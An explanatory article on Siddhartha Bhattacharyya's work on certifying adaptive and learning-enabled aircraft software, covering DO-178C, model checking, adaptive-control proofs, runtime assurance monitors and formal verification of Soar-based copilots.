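# Siddhartha Bhattacharyya on Certifying Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Aircraft Systems

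## Bhattacharyya's career and how aircraft software is approved

Siddhartha Bhattacharyya is a computer scientist at Florida Institute of Technology who works on proving that autonomous systems, many of them aircraft, behave safely. Much of his work concerns how a regulator can approve software whose behaviour its engineers cannot fix in advance. Certification is a regulator's formal approval that an aircraft, including its software, meets safety rules. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2015 report for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues observed that current certification assumes that engineers completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Software that adapts or learns does not fit that assumption well.

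His university profile, Florida Tech's *Siddhartha Bhattacharyya*, lists a first degree from BIT Mesra in India (2001), a master's from Iowa State University (2003) and a PhD from the University of Kentucky (2005). He taught at Kentucky State University from 2005 to 2012 and served as interim chair of its computer science division. As a summer research fellow at Pennsylvania State University's Applied Research Laboratory, he worked on mission control for autonomous underwater vehicles. Joint papers from 2006 and 2007 cover verifying such a controller and automatically generating its coordinating logic. From 2013 to 2016 he was a senior research engineer at Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, where he worked on programmes for NASA and several defence agencies. The NASA report dates from those years, as does a patent he shares with three colleagues, "Verifiable autonomy: A step towards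 pilot's license for autonomy".

He then moved to Florida Tech, where he is an associate professor and chairs the computer science and software engineering programme. His lab, ASSIST (Assured Safety, Security, and Intent with Systematic Tactics), specialises in formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways to model a system and analyse the model by computer. He and his collaborators have applied these methods to agents written in Soar, a framework for software that makes decisions using if-then rules. His current projects include TRANSCEND, which is funded by NASA and focuses on trustworthy autonomous agents for city transport.

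### From safety assessment to software level

Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that regulators approve a whole aircraft or engine, never its software alone. A manufacturer submitting a new type agrees with the authority on which regulations apply, then proposes how it will show that it meets them. It usually proposes to follow DO-178C, the main standard for civil aircraft software. Holloway and Graydon (2018) trace the series back to 1982 in *Explicate ’78*. The standard was completely rewritten in 1992, and the committee that finished the present version in 2011 was told to keep it compatible with the previous one wherever it reasonably could, so much of the text is older than 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way, but not necessarily the only way, to show compliance. According to the FAA's *Airborne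 Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that follows the standard should satisfy every objective for the level of its software.

That level comes from a safety assessment, which engineers carry out on the aircraft before considering code. For each function, such as navigation, fuel management or the autopilot, they ask what would happen if it failed. A function fails if it stops, works incorrectly or acts when it shouldn't, and Rushby notes that the last two are often worse than stopping. The most severe consequence sets the software level, from A down to E. The objective counts below come from a software vendor's guide, Ansys' *What is DO-178C*. Someone outside the development team must check the objectives marked "independent".

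| Level | Worst failure condition | Tolerable rate of that condition (Rushby) | Objectives (Ansys) | Of these, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight-hours | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | – | 0 | 0 |

Rushby reconstructs the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight-hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, it has 100 such conditions in total. For none of them to occur in the life of the fleet, each must be rarer than about once in a billion flight-hours (100 × 10 million).

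The failure rates and the objectives in the table are less closely connected than its layout implies. The rates describe how often something may go wrong, while the objectives all concern whether the software is correct, and a higher level has more of them. It is unclear why more evidence of correctness should produce a lower rate of failure. Rushby, writing about the 1992 version, called this a conundrum and said it had received little attention. He still judged the approach effective, crediting both the soundness of the objectives and an industry that investigates every accident and changes its aircraft slowly.

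### One requirement, from assessment to test

An invented example, a device that warns pilots when they are flying too low, shows what the objectives require. Rushby reports that real devices of this kind, enhanced ground-proximity warning systems, have largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground, which once caused half of all aviation deaths. Suppose the safety assessment for the invented device finds that a missed warning would noticeably reduce safety margins but would not by itself bring down the aircraft. That is a major failure condition, so the software is Level C.

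The aircraft's designers give the software team a system requirement to warn the crew when the aircraft is dangerously low and not set up to land. The team refines it into a high-level software requirement that when height above ground is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up, the alarm shall sound within one second. The team then writes a low-level requirement, detailed enough to program from. Ten times a second, the software must read the height and the gear position, then switch the alarm on if the height is below 500 feet and the gear is up, or off otherwise. A programmer turns this into a single if-statement with two conditions.

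At each step the team records a two-way link to the step before, a practice called traceability. An inspector can start from the 500-foot requirement and find its code and tests, or start from the if-statement and find out why it exists. In a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) describe the purpose of traceability as justifying every line of embedded code by a requirement.

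Testers then write tests from the requirement, not from the code. The alarm must sound at 499 feet with the gear up. It must stay off at 501 feet with the gear up and at 499 feet with the gear down. The standard also requires evidence that the program is robust, so a tester will try an impossible height. The tester has no expected result to write down for that test, because nobody has decided what the alarm should do when the altimeter fails. Writing tests often reveals gaps like this in the requirements before any code has run.

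*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) distinguishes two checks of whether a team has tested enough. Requirements coverage measures whether the tests exercise every requirement. Structural coverage measures which parts of the code ran during those tests, and its standard is stricter at higher levels. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result on its own. The three alarm tests happen to meet even the Level A standard, because one pair differs only in height (499 and 501 feet), another differs only in whether the gear is up or down, and the alarm changes in both pairs.

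Structural coverage is useful when the code contains something the requirements don't call for. Suppose a programmer added a line that mutes the alarm while a maintenance switch is on, and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test derived from the requirements turns it on, and the coverage tool lists the muting line as never executed. The team must then delete the line or justify it. Rushby points out that this depends on engineers deriving tests from the requirements but measuring coverage on the code.

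None of this shows that 500 feet was the right number. If a fast aircraft needs 1,000 feet of warning, the alarm software can meet all 62 of its objectives and still sound too late. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, the argument is that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. (Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, a gap that Dmitriev and colleagues later used.) Whether the system requirements themselves are sound is assessed in the separate safety process.

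### What model checking adds

Testing covers only a sample of a system's possible behaviours. Formal verification aims for a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property. Model checking automates the search for such a proof by exploring the model's possible behaviours. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a specific run of the model that breaks it. In *Model Checking*, the lecture for their 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis date the method to 1981 papers by Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, by Sifakis in France.

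In this example, the alarm has a cancel button and two states, Silent and Sounding. It moves from Silent to Sounding if the aircraft is low with its gear up. It returns to Silent if the pilot presses cancel or the aircraft is no longer low with its gear up. The property to check is that whenever the aircraft is low with its gear up, the next state is Sounding.

There are three yes-or-no inputs (low, gear up, cancel pressed) and two states, which makes sixteen combinations, and a checker can go through them all. Fifteen satisfy the property. The other one gives a two-step counterexample:

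1. The alarm is Silent, the aircraft sinks below 500 feet with its gear up, and the alarm moves to Sounding.
2. The pilot presses cancel while the aircraft is still low, and the alarm goes back to Silent.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. A test in which the pilot presses cancel just as the aircraft climbs back through 500 feet runs the same line of code and passes, because by then the alarm ought to stop. Every coverage measure could reach 100 per cent with the fault still in place. The counterexample does not show what to change. The button may be a mistake, or pilots may need ten seconds of quiet, in which case the requirement should allow for it.

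Sixteen combinations are trivial to check, but thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion, so practical checkers handle whole sets of states as formulas instead of listing them one by one. Even an exhaustive search covers only the model that engineers wrote. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues checked a software copilot in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021). Because their model left out the aircraft's dynamics, the tool produced a run in which the throttle reached its maximum and the altitude stayed at zero. A spurious result like this is less dangerous than a proof about a model that does not match the code, which gives unjustified confidence in the software. The FAA accepts formal methods as part of the evidence for certification under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C.

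### Frozen models, adaptation and learning in flight

So far, we have assumed that the alarm used in flight is the same one the team tested. Whether it is depends on when and how the software can change.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 study for the FAA by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, defines an adaptive system as one whose behaviour changes through active feedback, in pursuit of a goal, as the system or its surroundings change. If the alarm looks up its threshold in a table, 500 feet at low speed and 1,000 at high speed, its behaviour varies in flight. But it is not adaptive by this definition, because feedback does not change the thresholds, which engineers chose beforehand and can test. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, however, counts gain scheduling, in which a flight controller switches between settings worked out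 in advance, as a partial form of adaptive control. He adds that truly adaptive controllers, those using learning algorithms, had not been deployed commercially by then.

An alarm with run-time adaptation would measure how quickly its aircraft recovers from a descent and keep adjusting its threshold to suit. It might use only a fixed formula with one changing number. Learning in flight is the special case of run-time adaptation in which the part that changes came from machine learning. If the alarm used a neural network to recognise rising ground in camera images, new images would keep changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A frozen model is the same network with training finished on the ground and the weights held constant in service.

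The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays static in operation, from "learning" AI, which changes. According to a passage from the roadmap quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, learning systems may adapt "in a manner that degrades performance".

Freezing a network means that ground test results still apply in flight, but it does not improve traceability. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match individual weights to the functions they serve. They also cite a finding that one randomly chosen input could execute 100 per cent of a network's code, because the network's behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights rather than on the branches that coverage tools count. A network that learns in flight has the same problems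 and is also harder to predict. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, engineers can predict the performance of an adaptive system only if they know its learning history, and for an aircraft in service most of that history comes after certification.

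## Why adaptive and learning software resists certification: the 2015 NASA report

NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, published in March 2015. Bhattacharyya and Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins wrote it with David Musliner, Joseph Mueller and Eric Engstrom of Smart Information Flow Technologies in Minneapolis.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues expected future aircraft to use adaptive control to stay safe in adverse conditions. They also expected unmanned aircraft to fly alongside crewed ones, with software making the high-level decisions that pilots normally make. They surveyed the adaptive and intelligent algorithms proposed for civil aviation, sorted them by approach and identified the obstacles to certifying each. In June 2015 they presented a ten-page version at a conference on unmanned aircraft in Denver. There they also offered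 mitigation strategies that they said "may make it possible to overcome" the challenges.

### The assumption that adaptation breaks

A ground test is evidence about a later flight only if the software will respond to the same input in the same way both times. Conventional software does this, so a regulator can approve one fixed configuration using evidence that engineers gathered beforehand. An adaptive system's response to the same input can change over time. For that reason, Tate, Grier and colleagues, in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, call comprehensive testing impractical or impossible and recommend licensing such systems on evidence instead.

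Certification problems begin with the requirements, before any testing. Rushby points out in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009) that the requirements for a fully adaptive system are deliberately incomplete, because the system will learn some of its behaviour in flight. More careful engineering would not remove this gap, because a designer who could specify the right response to every situation would have little need for adaptation.

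The 2015 report separates adaptive control algorithms, which adjust the settings of a flight controller, from artificial intelligence algorithms, which include neural networks and other machine learning. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review for the car industry, group the report's certification challenges under four headings:

- **Comprehensive requirements.** Standards call for requirements that completely describe the system's behaviour. The report presents this as the hardest challenge.
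- **Verifiable requirements.** Engineers may be unable to state at design time what counts as passing a test. It is also unclear what code coverage means for an AI algorithm.
- **Documented design.** Developers of adaptive algorithms rarely had certification paperwork in mind. Scattered open-source communities wrote many of the AI algorithms, and reconstructing the documentation and traceability afterwards is hard.
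- **Transparent design.** Regulators expect a design they can follow and a conventional implementation. Adaptive systems are more complex and often non-deterministic, which makes it harder to show that they contain no unintended functions.

These challenges affect the two families of algorithm unequally. Jacklin, a NASA engineer writing about adaptive flight controllers in 2008, reviewed 25 topics in the previous version of the software standard and judged six harder for adaptive systems. The six cover requirements, test cases, verification planning, the certification plan and development records, but not design documents or traceability. An adaptive controller can be a few lines of well-understood mathematics, so the difficulty is mostly in specifying what the software should do and checking that it does it. With a large neural network, it is also hard to explain how the software works.

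Jacklin also reports that some software developers object, arguing that adaptive software can satisfy every guideline in the standard by the usual methods. The rule by which a controller adapts is ordinary fixed code, so engineers can specify it, test it and prove properties of it before the aircraft flies.

### A worked example

This example is invented and far simpler than any aircraft. Let x be the error in the aircraft's pitch, meaning the gap between the angle the pilot wants and the actual angle. Write x' for the rate at which x changes per second. Left alone, the error grows in proportion to its size, and the controller pushes back with a control input u:

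x' = ax + u, where u = −kx

The number k is the gain, which sets how hard the controller pushes for a given error. If engineers knew a, they could fix k at some larger value and the error would die away. Suppose they do not know a, because it differs between aircraft and changes with damage. They can let the gain adapt instead, starting from zero:

k' = γx²

The gain rises whenever there is an error, and γ sets how fast. To prove that this works, pick any number k* larger than a and define

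V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

V is never negative, and it measures how far the error is from zero and the gain is from k*. Its rate of change is

V' = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x²

Since k* is larger than a, V falls whenever there is an error and never rises. Neither the error nor the gain can grow without bound, and the error shrinks to zero. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. The proof holds for every constant value of a, and they can complete it before the first flight, so they can verify some properties of an adaptive system in advance.

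The proof leaves open which controller the aircraft will end up with. Dividing the rate of change of x² by that of k gives d(x²)/dk = 2(a − k)/γ. If x₀ is the starting error, integrating gives

x² = x₀² + (2ak − k²)/γ

Adaptation ends when x reaches zero, at a gain of a + √(a² + γx₀²). The error is largest when k equals a. With a and γ both set to 1, three starting errors give these results:

| Starting error | Largest error | Final gain |
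|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 4.16 |

The same code has produced three different controllers. The one in the last row corrects a later disturbance about three times as fast as the one in the top row. In the top row, an error of 0.01 is too small to raise the gain quickly, so it grows a hundredfold over about five seconds before the controller reduces it. The stability proof covers all three cases, including this one.

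Each step of the approval process is now difficult. A requirement that the error shall return to zero is easy to verify but permits the hundredfold growth. A requirement that the error shall never exceed 2 would be more useful, but the largest error depends on a. Engineers can therefore verify this requirement only if they first state a range for a, even though adaptation was meant to work without knowing a.

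A tester who starts with an error of 1 sees it peak at 1.41 and the gain settle at 2.41. If the tester repeats this without resetting the software, the error never exceeds 1 and the gain settles at 2.73. Both results are correct, because the second test starts with the gain left over from the first. For a real aircraft, no simple formula gives the expected result.

Structural coverage helps no more here than it does for a neural network, because one test achieves full coverage at every software level regardless of which gains the controller has reached. Traceability is similarly limited. The line of code that updates the gain can be traced to a requirement, but the value 2.73 can be traced only to the aircraft's history.

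The worst problem takes longer to appear. Suppose a slight misalignment constantly pushes the nose to one side, adding 0.1 to x'. The error now settles at a small value instead of zero, so the gain never stops rising. It goes from 2.41 to about 3.7 in ten minutes and passes 7.2 after a little over two hours. This is harmless in the idealised equations, but if the control surfaces respond a fifth of a second late, any gain above about 7.2 makes the aircraft oscillate more and more widely. A ten-minute test would miss the problem. The proof is correct, but only for an aircraft with no constant push and no delay.

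The adaptive controller on one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes kept its gains as high as it could and lowered them when signs of instability appeared. Rushby attributes a fatal X-15 crash to adaptive control and lists it among the reasons for caution in his slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*.

### What a stability proof leaves out

Jacklin accepts that Lyapunov proofs are sound but doubts that they will ever provide the assurance that certification requires. Such a proof depends on a model of the aircraft for every flight condition of interest. If damage changes the aircraft in a way the model does not allow for, the proof no longer applies. In the example, damage that reversed the effect of the control would make the error grow, which would raise the gain and make the error grow faster. A Lyapunov proof also does not guarantee how quickly the controller learns, and a controller that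 learns too slowly may be useless. Jacklin also worries that certification officials may give little weight to a proof that only specialists can follow.

Engineers usually judge a conventional controller by its margins, which measure how far it is from instability. Jacklin notes that these margins lose their meaning when the gains keep changing. Another standard safeguard is to run two independently designed versions of the software and compare their outputs. But two adaptive controllers might reach the same end state by different routes, so a disagreement along the way would not show that either had failed.

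He expects certification to rely heavily on high-fidelity simulation, because it can include noise and other effects that the mathematics leaves out. But simulation can test only a sample of the possible conditions. Trying every combination of five values for each of ten uncertain quantities takes nearly ten million runs. Engineers at NASA Langley had a tool that finds problems in fewer runs by searching in the direction in which stability falls fastest, but it cannot prove that there are no problems.

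Jacklin grants that developers who think the standard is already adequate can produce all the documents it requires. But the standard gives no measure of whether those documents are good enough, and in 2008 there was no approved adaptive controller to compare them with. This complaint is narrower than the 2015 report's, and experience could resolve it.

One way to gain experience with adaptive software is to use it in less demanding roles. Jacklin describes an autopilot in Cirrus light aircraft that levels the wings at the press of a button, even from 75 degrees of roll. It was approved as a pilot's tool, not as an automatic adaptive controller. He suggests that adaptive software might similarly qualify for a lower safety category if it acts only when a pilot turns it on. That would make certification easier, but it would rule out adaptation that has to act faster than a pilot can.

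### Moving the burden to requirements

Honeywell engineers Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj studied the same problem for NASA in 2013. Their study, *Final Report - Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, traced the difficulty to requirements-based testing, which assumes that the software does not adapt. They expanded this explanation for the FAA in 2016, with Kurt Woodham of NASA. They started from almost the same premise as the 2015 report, that assurance requires engineers to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. They then worked through the DO-178C objectives that would be hard to meet for one adaptive flight controller.

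They concluded that the problem is mainly how to write correct and complete requirements, and that engineers should solve it for the whole system before turning to the software. Their method restricts adaptation enough that its consequences can be proved. Engineers specify when the controller may adapt, the range each learned value may take, and what happens if a value leaves that range. Monitors check in flight that the assumptions behind the proof still hold. Formal methods replace much of the testing used for conventional software, because there are too many possible learned states to test.

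Two of their techniques would limit the drifting gain in the example. A range limit could stop k at 6, safely below the point where oscillation starts. A dead band could switch adaptation off whenever the error is below 0.1. Once the gain has reached 2.41, the constant push of 0.1 produces an error of only 0.07, so the gain would stay at that value.

Both fixes have drawbacks. With its gain limited to 6, the controller cannot save an aircraft if damage leaves *a* above 6. The dead band works only against small disturbances. A disturbance of 1 would keep the error above 0.1 until the gain reached 11, well into the dangerous range. To rely on the dead band alone, engineers would have to show that the disturbance never exceeds about 0.6. But the fixes give engineers a definite claim about the world to investigate before flight, instead of an open-ended hope that adaptation will cope.

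Wilkinson and colleagues say that their approach requires no major change to existing regulation. This is more optimistic than the 2015 report, which describes "serious barriers", and it depends partly on techniques that did not exist. They had no way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes, and no equivalent of structural coverage to show how much of that space engineers had examined. They had not finished analyzing the DO-178C objectives. They also knew of no reliable test for whether a set of requirements is complete, which is the most serious gap because their approach relies on complete requirements.

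### Guarding an untrusted controller

Another approach, runtime assurance, is an alternative to verifying the adaptive component in full. It monitors the untrusted component in operation and switches to a trusted one when a safety limit is near. Rushby describes one version, the Simplex architecture, by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers certify a conventional controller and work out the region of flight from which it can always recover. The adaptive controller flies the aircraft inside that region while a monitor tracks a Lyapunov function. When the aircraft reaches the boundary, the certified controller takes over.

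In the example, the certified controller might have a fixed gain of 4, and the monitor might switch to it whenever the error exceeds 2. If the adaptive gain drifted too high, the oscillations would grow until the error exceeded 2, and the fixed controller would then damp them out. The regulator would need evidence that the monitor works, that switching at 2 is early enough, and that a gain of 4 suits the aircraft, but would not need to know what the adaptive controller had learned.

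Rushby finds this attractive for everyday efficiency. A conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of gains for different combinations of speed, height and weight, and engineers have to certify each one. If the adaptive controller provided the performance, controllers that served only as a backup would have to be safe but wouldn't have to perform especially well, so far fewer sets might be enough.

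Rockwell Collins later became part of Collins Aerospace, where Cofer and others have built such systems around neural networks. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup each planned an escape route. A runtime monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and chose between the plans. In one case, the team used a deliberately defective network, which tests the monitor better than a network that performs well.

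The arrangement helps only if the monitor and backup are easier to verify than the component they guard. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) identifies this requirement as a potential problem. In its demonstration, a learned component used camera images to find the centre of a taxiway and steer the aircraft along it. A monitor can detect that the component has misread an image only if it has another source of information about the taxiway's position. The engineers used several different monitors built on conventional algorithms. Without an independent source of information, a simple monitor may not be possible.

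### When the aircraft is damaged

Runtime assurance is weakest after serious damage to the aircraft, which is the situation that most often motivates adaptive control. The certified controller may no longer be able to fly the damaged aircraft, so falling back on it could be fatal. The adaptive controller has to take over instead, which requires some way to decide when to switch.

In his 2009 paper, Rushby proposed basing that decision on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case spells out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, including every assumption the conventional controller relies on. Monitors could check those assumptions in flight and hand over to the adaptive controller only when one fails. Engineers would have to show only that they had dealt with the particular hazards a learning algorithm creates,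 not that the algorithm is "correct".

A long argument can look convincing and still be wrong, so Rushby tried checking part of one automatically. He modelled a pair of computers that perform the same calculation and signal a fault if their answers differ. The model checker found a counterexample in which both computers failed and produced the same wrong answer. After further rounds of checking, he proved that the pair always either signals a fault or gives the right output under three assumptions, one of which is that the computers receive correct data whenever they receive the same data. Engineers still need evidence that these assumptions hold on a real aircraft.

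The monitor remains the weak point. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, automatic fault detection treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second as implausible and reset part of the electronics. The roll was real, and the pilots lost all their instruments while trying to recover from it. A monitor that wrongly declared a healthy aircraft damaged would likewise switch it to the less trusted controller, however reliable the normal one was. Rushby found that when a monitor can trigger adaptive behaviour, the safety of the whole system depends mainly on the chance that the monitor is perfect.

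Rushby is blunter in his slides. He considers automatic switchover impossible to certify and says pilots would never use a manual switch. Leaving the adaptive controller on all the time avoids the switch but brings back the original certification problem. He also questions how much damaged aircraft need adaptive control. Its supporters often cite the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics at Sioux City and the 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh when its rudder jammed hard over. He argues that the preferred solution in both cases is a better aeroplane.

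## Proving that rule-based agents behave safely

A pilot earns a licence by showing an examiner that they can handle a published list of tasks, including emergencies. Bhattacharyya, Jennifer Davis and two colleagues used that idea in the title of their patent on a "pilot's license for autonomy", which Florida Tech dates to October 2016.

*Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, a poster by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues from the same line of work, suggests what such an examination might cover. The team took its requirements from training standards for human pilots and used a model checker in place of an examiner. A software agent would have to tell whether the aircraft's systems were working normally and recover from unusual attitudes, lost communications and departures from the flight plan.

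Tate and colleagues, who made their own licensing proposal in March 2016, suggest that the preconditions of a proof could become restrictions on the licence. If a proof assumed a certain environment or mission, the licence would cover only that environment or mission.

### How a Soar agent decides

Bhattacharyya and his co-authors built their agents in Soar, which *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes as a canonical cognitive architecture. A Soar agent has a working memory, which holds facts about the current situation, and a long-term memory, which holds if-then rules. An operator is something the agent can do next, such as begin a take-off or warn the pilot. Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, divide the agent's decision cycle into five phases:

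1. **Input.** New sensor readings enter working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions match fires, in parallel. Some rules propose operators and attach preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that a third is prohibited. This continues until no more rules fire.
3. **Decision.** A fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects one operator.
4. **Application.** Rules for that operator change working memory.
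5. **Output.** Any resulting commands go to the aircraft.

When the preferences do not single out one operator, Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it. The agent can then add the solution to its own program as a new rule, a process known as chunking, so that it does not reach the same impasse again.

Each rule has explicit conditions and effects, so engineers can translate it into logic. They can also trace it to a requirement, unlike a neural network's weights. But rules can still conflict with each other, and Bhattacharyya points out in the poster's abstract that methods for designing rule-based agents cannot diagnose these conflicts, either at design time or after the agent has adapted.

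### An engine failure on take-off

In 2018 Bhattacharyya, Natasha Neogi of NASA Langley and three co-authors described an automatic translator from Soar to UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. Their example was a software copilot for an airliner-sized cargo aircraft. Its 15 rules covered the speed callouts in a normal take-off and the response to an engine failure. If an engine fails above 80 knots but below a speed called V1, the crew should abandon the take-off. Above V1 the aircraft would probably run off the end of the runway if the crew tried to stop, so they continue the take-off and treat the failure as an airborne emergency.

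The translator turned each rule into a machine with two states, Start and Run. The rule's conditions became a guard on the move from Start to Run, and its actions became the changes made during that move. Until the agent reached its goal, a scheduler repeatedly triggered a machine whose guard was true.

UPPAAL proved that the copilot responds correctly when the crew has to abandon a take-off. But when the team checked the callouts in a normal take-off, it stopped with an out-of-range error. The programmers had given the agent a counter to keep it busy while it waited for an event, and the counter had no upper limit. Simulation had never exposed the fault because an event had always arrived before the counter overflowed.

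### A drone that loses its radio link

Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues wanted agents to copy what people do to keep routine flights safe. They read 29 incident reports about arrivals at Charlotte airport and found 99 statements describing such behaviour, which they grouped into 19 strategies. One strategy is to prepare an alternative plan and decide in advance what should trigger it.

They applied these strategies to a Soar agent flying a remotely operated cargo drone. If the drone loses contact with its ground station, its response depends on the area below:

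| Area below | Timer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Populated to lightly populated | 1 minute | Return to base if the link is still down when the timer expires |
| Lightly populated | 8 minutes | Return to base if the link is still down when the timer expires |
| Unpopulated | 1 minute | Descend to try to regain the link, then climb and continue the mission |

Two of these plans apply over a lightly populated area, which creates an impasse from which the agent can learn. Its designers set one safety limit, which bars the drone from flying over a populated area for more than a minute without a link. Over a series of trial flights, the agent added timers of two and four minutes and learned to prefer shorter ones. Neogi and colleagues interpret this as a preference for checking the ground below more often, because the agent's forecasts of its position were uncertain. One learned rule ranks the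 two-minute timer above the four-minute timer whenever both are available, and an engineer can read that rule and decide whether it is sensible.

The team then used UPPAAL to verify six requirements, including that the agent starts a timer when it loses the link and that it turns the drone round if a one-minute timer expires over a populated area. The sixth was that learned rules resolve ties between operators. UPPAAL took about 1.2 seconds on a laptop to confirm that a tie occurs, and about 21 seconds to confirm that the agent resolves it with the best learned solution.

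The times are for a single small agent, so they do not show how quickly the work grows as rules are added, although Neogi and colleagues say that the results demonstrate scalability. The six requirements also do not cover the safety limit itself. A drone that turns round after a minute may still be over the city, and proving that it isn't would require its speed and a map.

In the journal paper *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, Neogi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) study the same kind of emergency and prove that the translation from Soar to UPPAAL is correct. Without this proof, a property could hold in the translated model but fail in the agent. Their method also works regardless of how the agent learned its rules.

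### An air taxi with a software copilot

From 2020 to 2023, Bhattacharyya worked with Collins Aerospace on a NASA-funded project called AHMIIAS (Assured Human-Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems). An increasingly autonomous system performs more functions without human control than today's systems do. The project's main example is a Soar copilot for an air taxi, whose human pilot always makes the final decision. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the copilot in their 2021 study and tested it in a flight simulator on a model of the AW609 tilt-rotor aircraft.

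They gave the copilot two emergencies to handle:

- **Unreliable GPS.** Tall buildings disrupt the GPS signal. The agent notices that the GPS position disagrees with those from a laser sensor and an inertial sensor, and it warns the pilot, who accepts or rejects the warning.
- **Blocked landing pad.** The pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the pad and abandons the landing. The agent suggests another site and explains its choice. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

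The team first modelled the pilot, the agent and the sensors as separate components and wrote a contract for each in a tool called AGREE. A contract states what a component guarantees, given assumptions about its inputs. AGREE can then prove properties of the whole system from the contracts, without examining how each component works.

The pilot's contract is to agree or disagree with every warning about a sensor. Engineers cannot impose requirements on a person, but if they write down the expected behaviour, they can test it in a simulator. A display can enforce some of that behaviour, for instance by greying out the abort button when the aircraft is not landing.

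Under its contract, the agent keeps using the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available. One of the nine team properties is that the sensor in use does not change if the pilot disagrees with a warning. This follows directly from the contract, which allows a change only after the pilot has agreed.

Another result is that the agent can never class exactly one sensor as reliable. It classes a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close to that of at least one other. If GPS is close to the laser sensor, the laser sensor is also close to GPS, so both count. But "reliable" here means only that two sensors agree. If two sensors drifted to the same wrong position, the agent would reject the one that was right, and every contract could still hold.

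### Translating the take-off rule

The AGREE proofs show that the team is safe if the agent satisfies its contract. To check the agent itself, the researchers wrote a second translator, from Soar to the nuXmv model checker.

One Soar rule covers take-off. If the agent is in its take-off state, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9, it proposes the operator "takeoff". The translator expands Soar's shorthand into full variable names and turns the rule into one line of a case statement. With the names shortened again for readability, the result is:

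```
next(operator) = case
    phase = run & name = takeoff & mode = vertical
        & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
    TRUE : operator;
esac
```

The model alternates between a start phase, where it checks which operators' conditions hold, and a run phase, where the selected operator takes effect. If the throttle is at 0.5 and the other conditions hold, the next operator is "takeoff". If the throttle is at 0.95, this rule does not apply and the last line leaves the operator unchanged.

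A case statement uses the first line that applies, so the translator puts rules with a priority above the rest. This gives only two levels of priority, while Soar has eight kinds of preference. If two rules without priority both match, Soar may reach an impasse, but the model takes whichever line comes first. A proof could therefore cover a choice that the real agent would not make.

The team ran 24 queries on the GPS scenario and 26 on the blocked landing pad. The runs took 6 to 67 steps for GPS and 44 to 140 for the landing pad. The team used some queries to check whether the agent could reach a given state, and others to check whether a condition always held, such as the throttle staying at or below 1.0. It used a third group to check whether one event always led to another, such as an excessive GPS error leading the agent to mark the sensor as unreliable.

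Together, the modelling, simulation and proofs exposed nine errors:

| Where the error was | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent design | No response to the pilot agreeing or disagreeing, because other software handled it |
| Agent design | No throttle rule for a value of exactly 0.9 |
| Agent design | No response to the pilot's choice after an aborted landing |
| Agent design | No rule to clear the abort signal afterwards |
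| Agent design | No check that the replacement sensor is reliable |
| Translation | An internal Soar variable included unnecessarily |
| Translation | Some variables declared as whole numbers but used as decimals |
| Agent requirements | Misplaced parentheses in the formula for recommending a sensor |
| Pilot requirements | Choice of landing site made one step too late |

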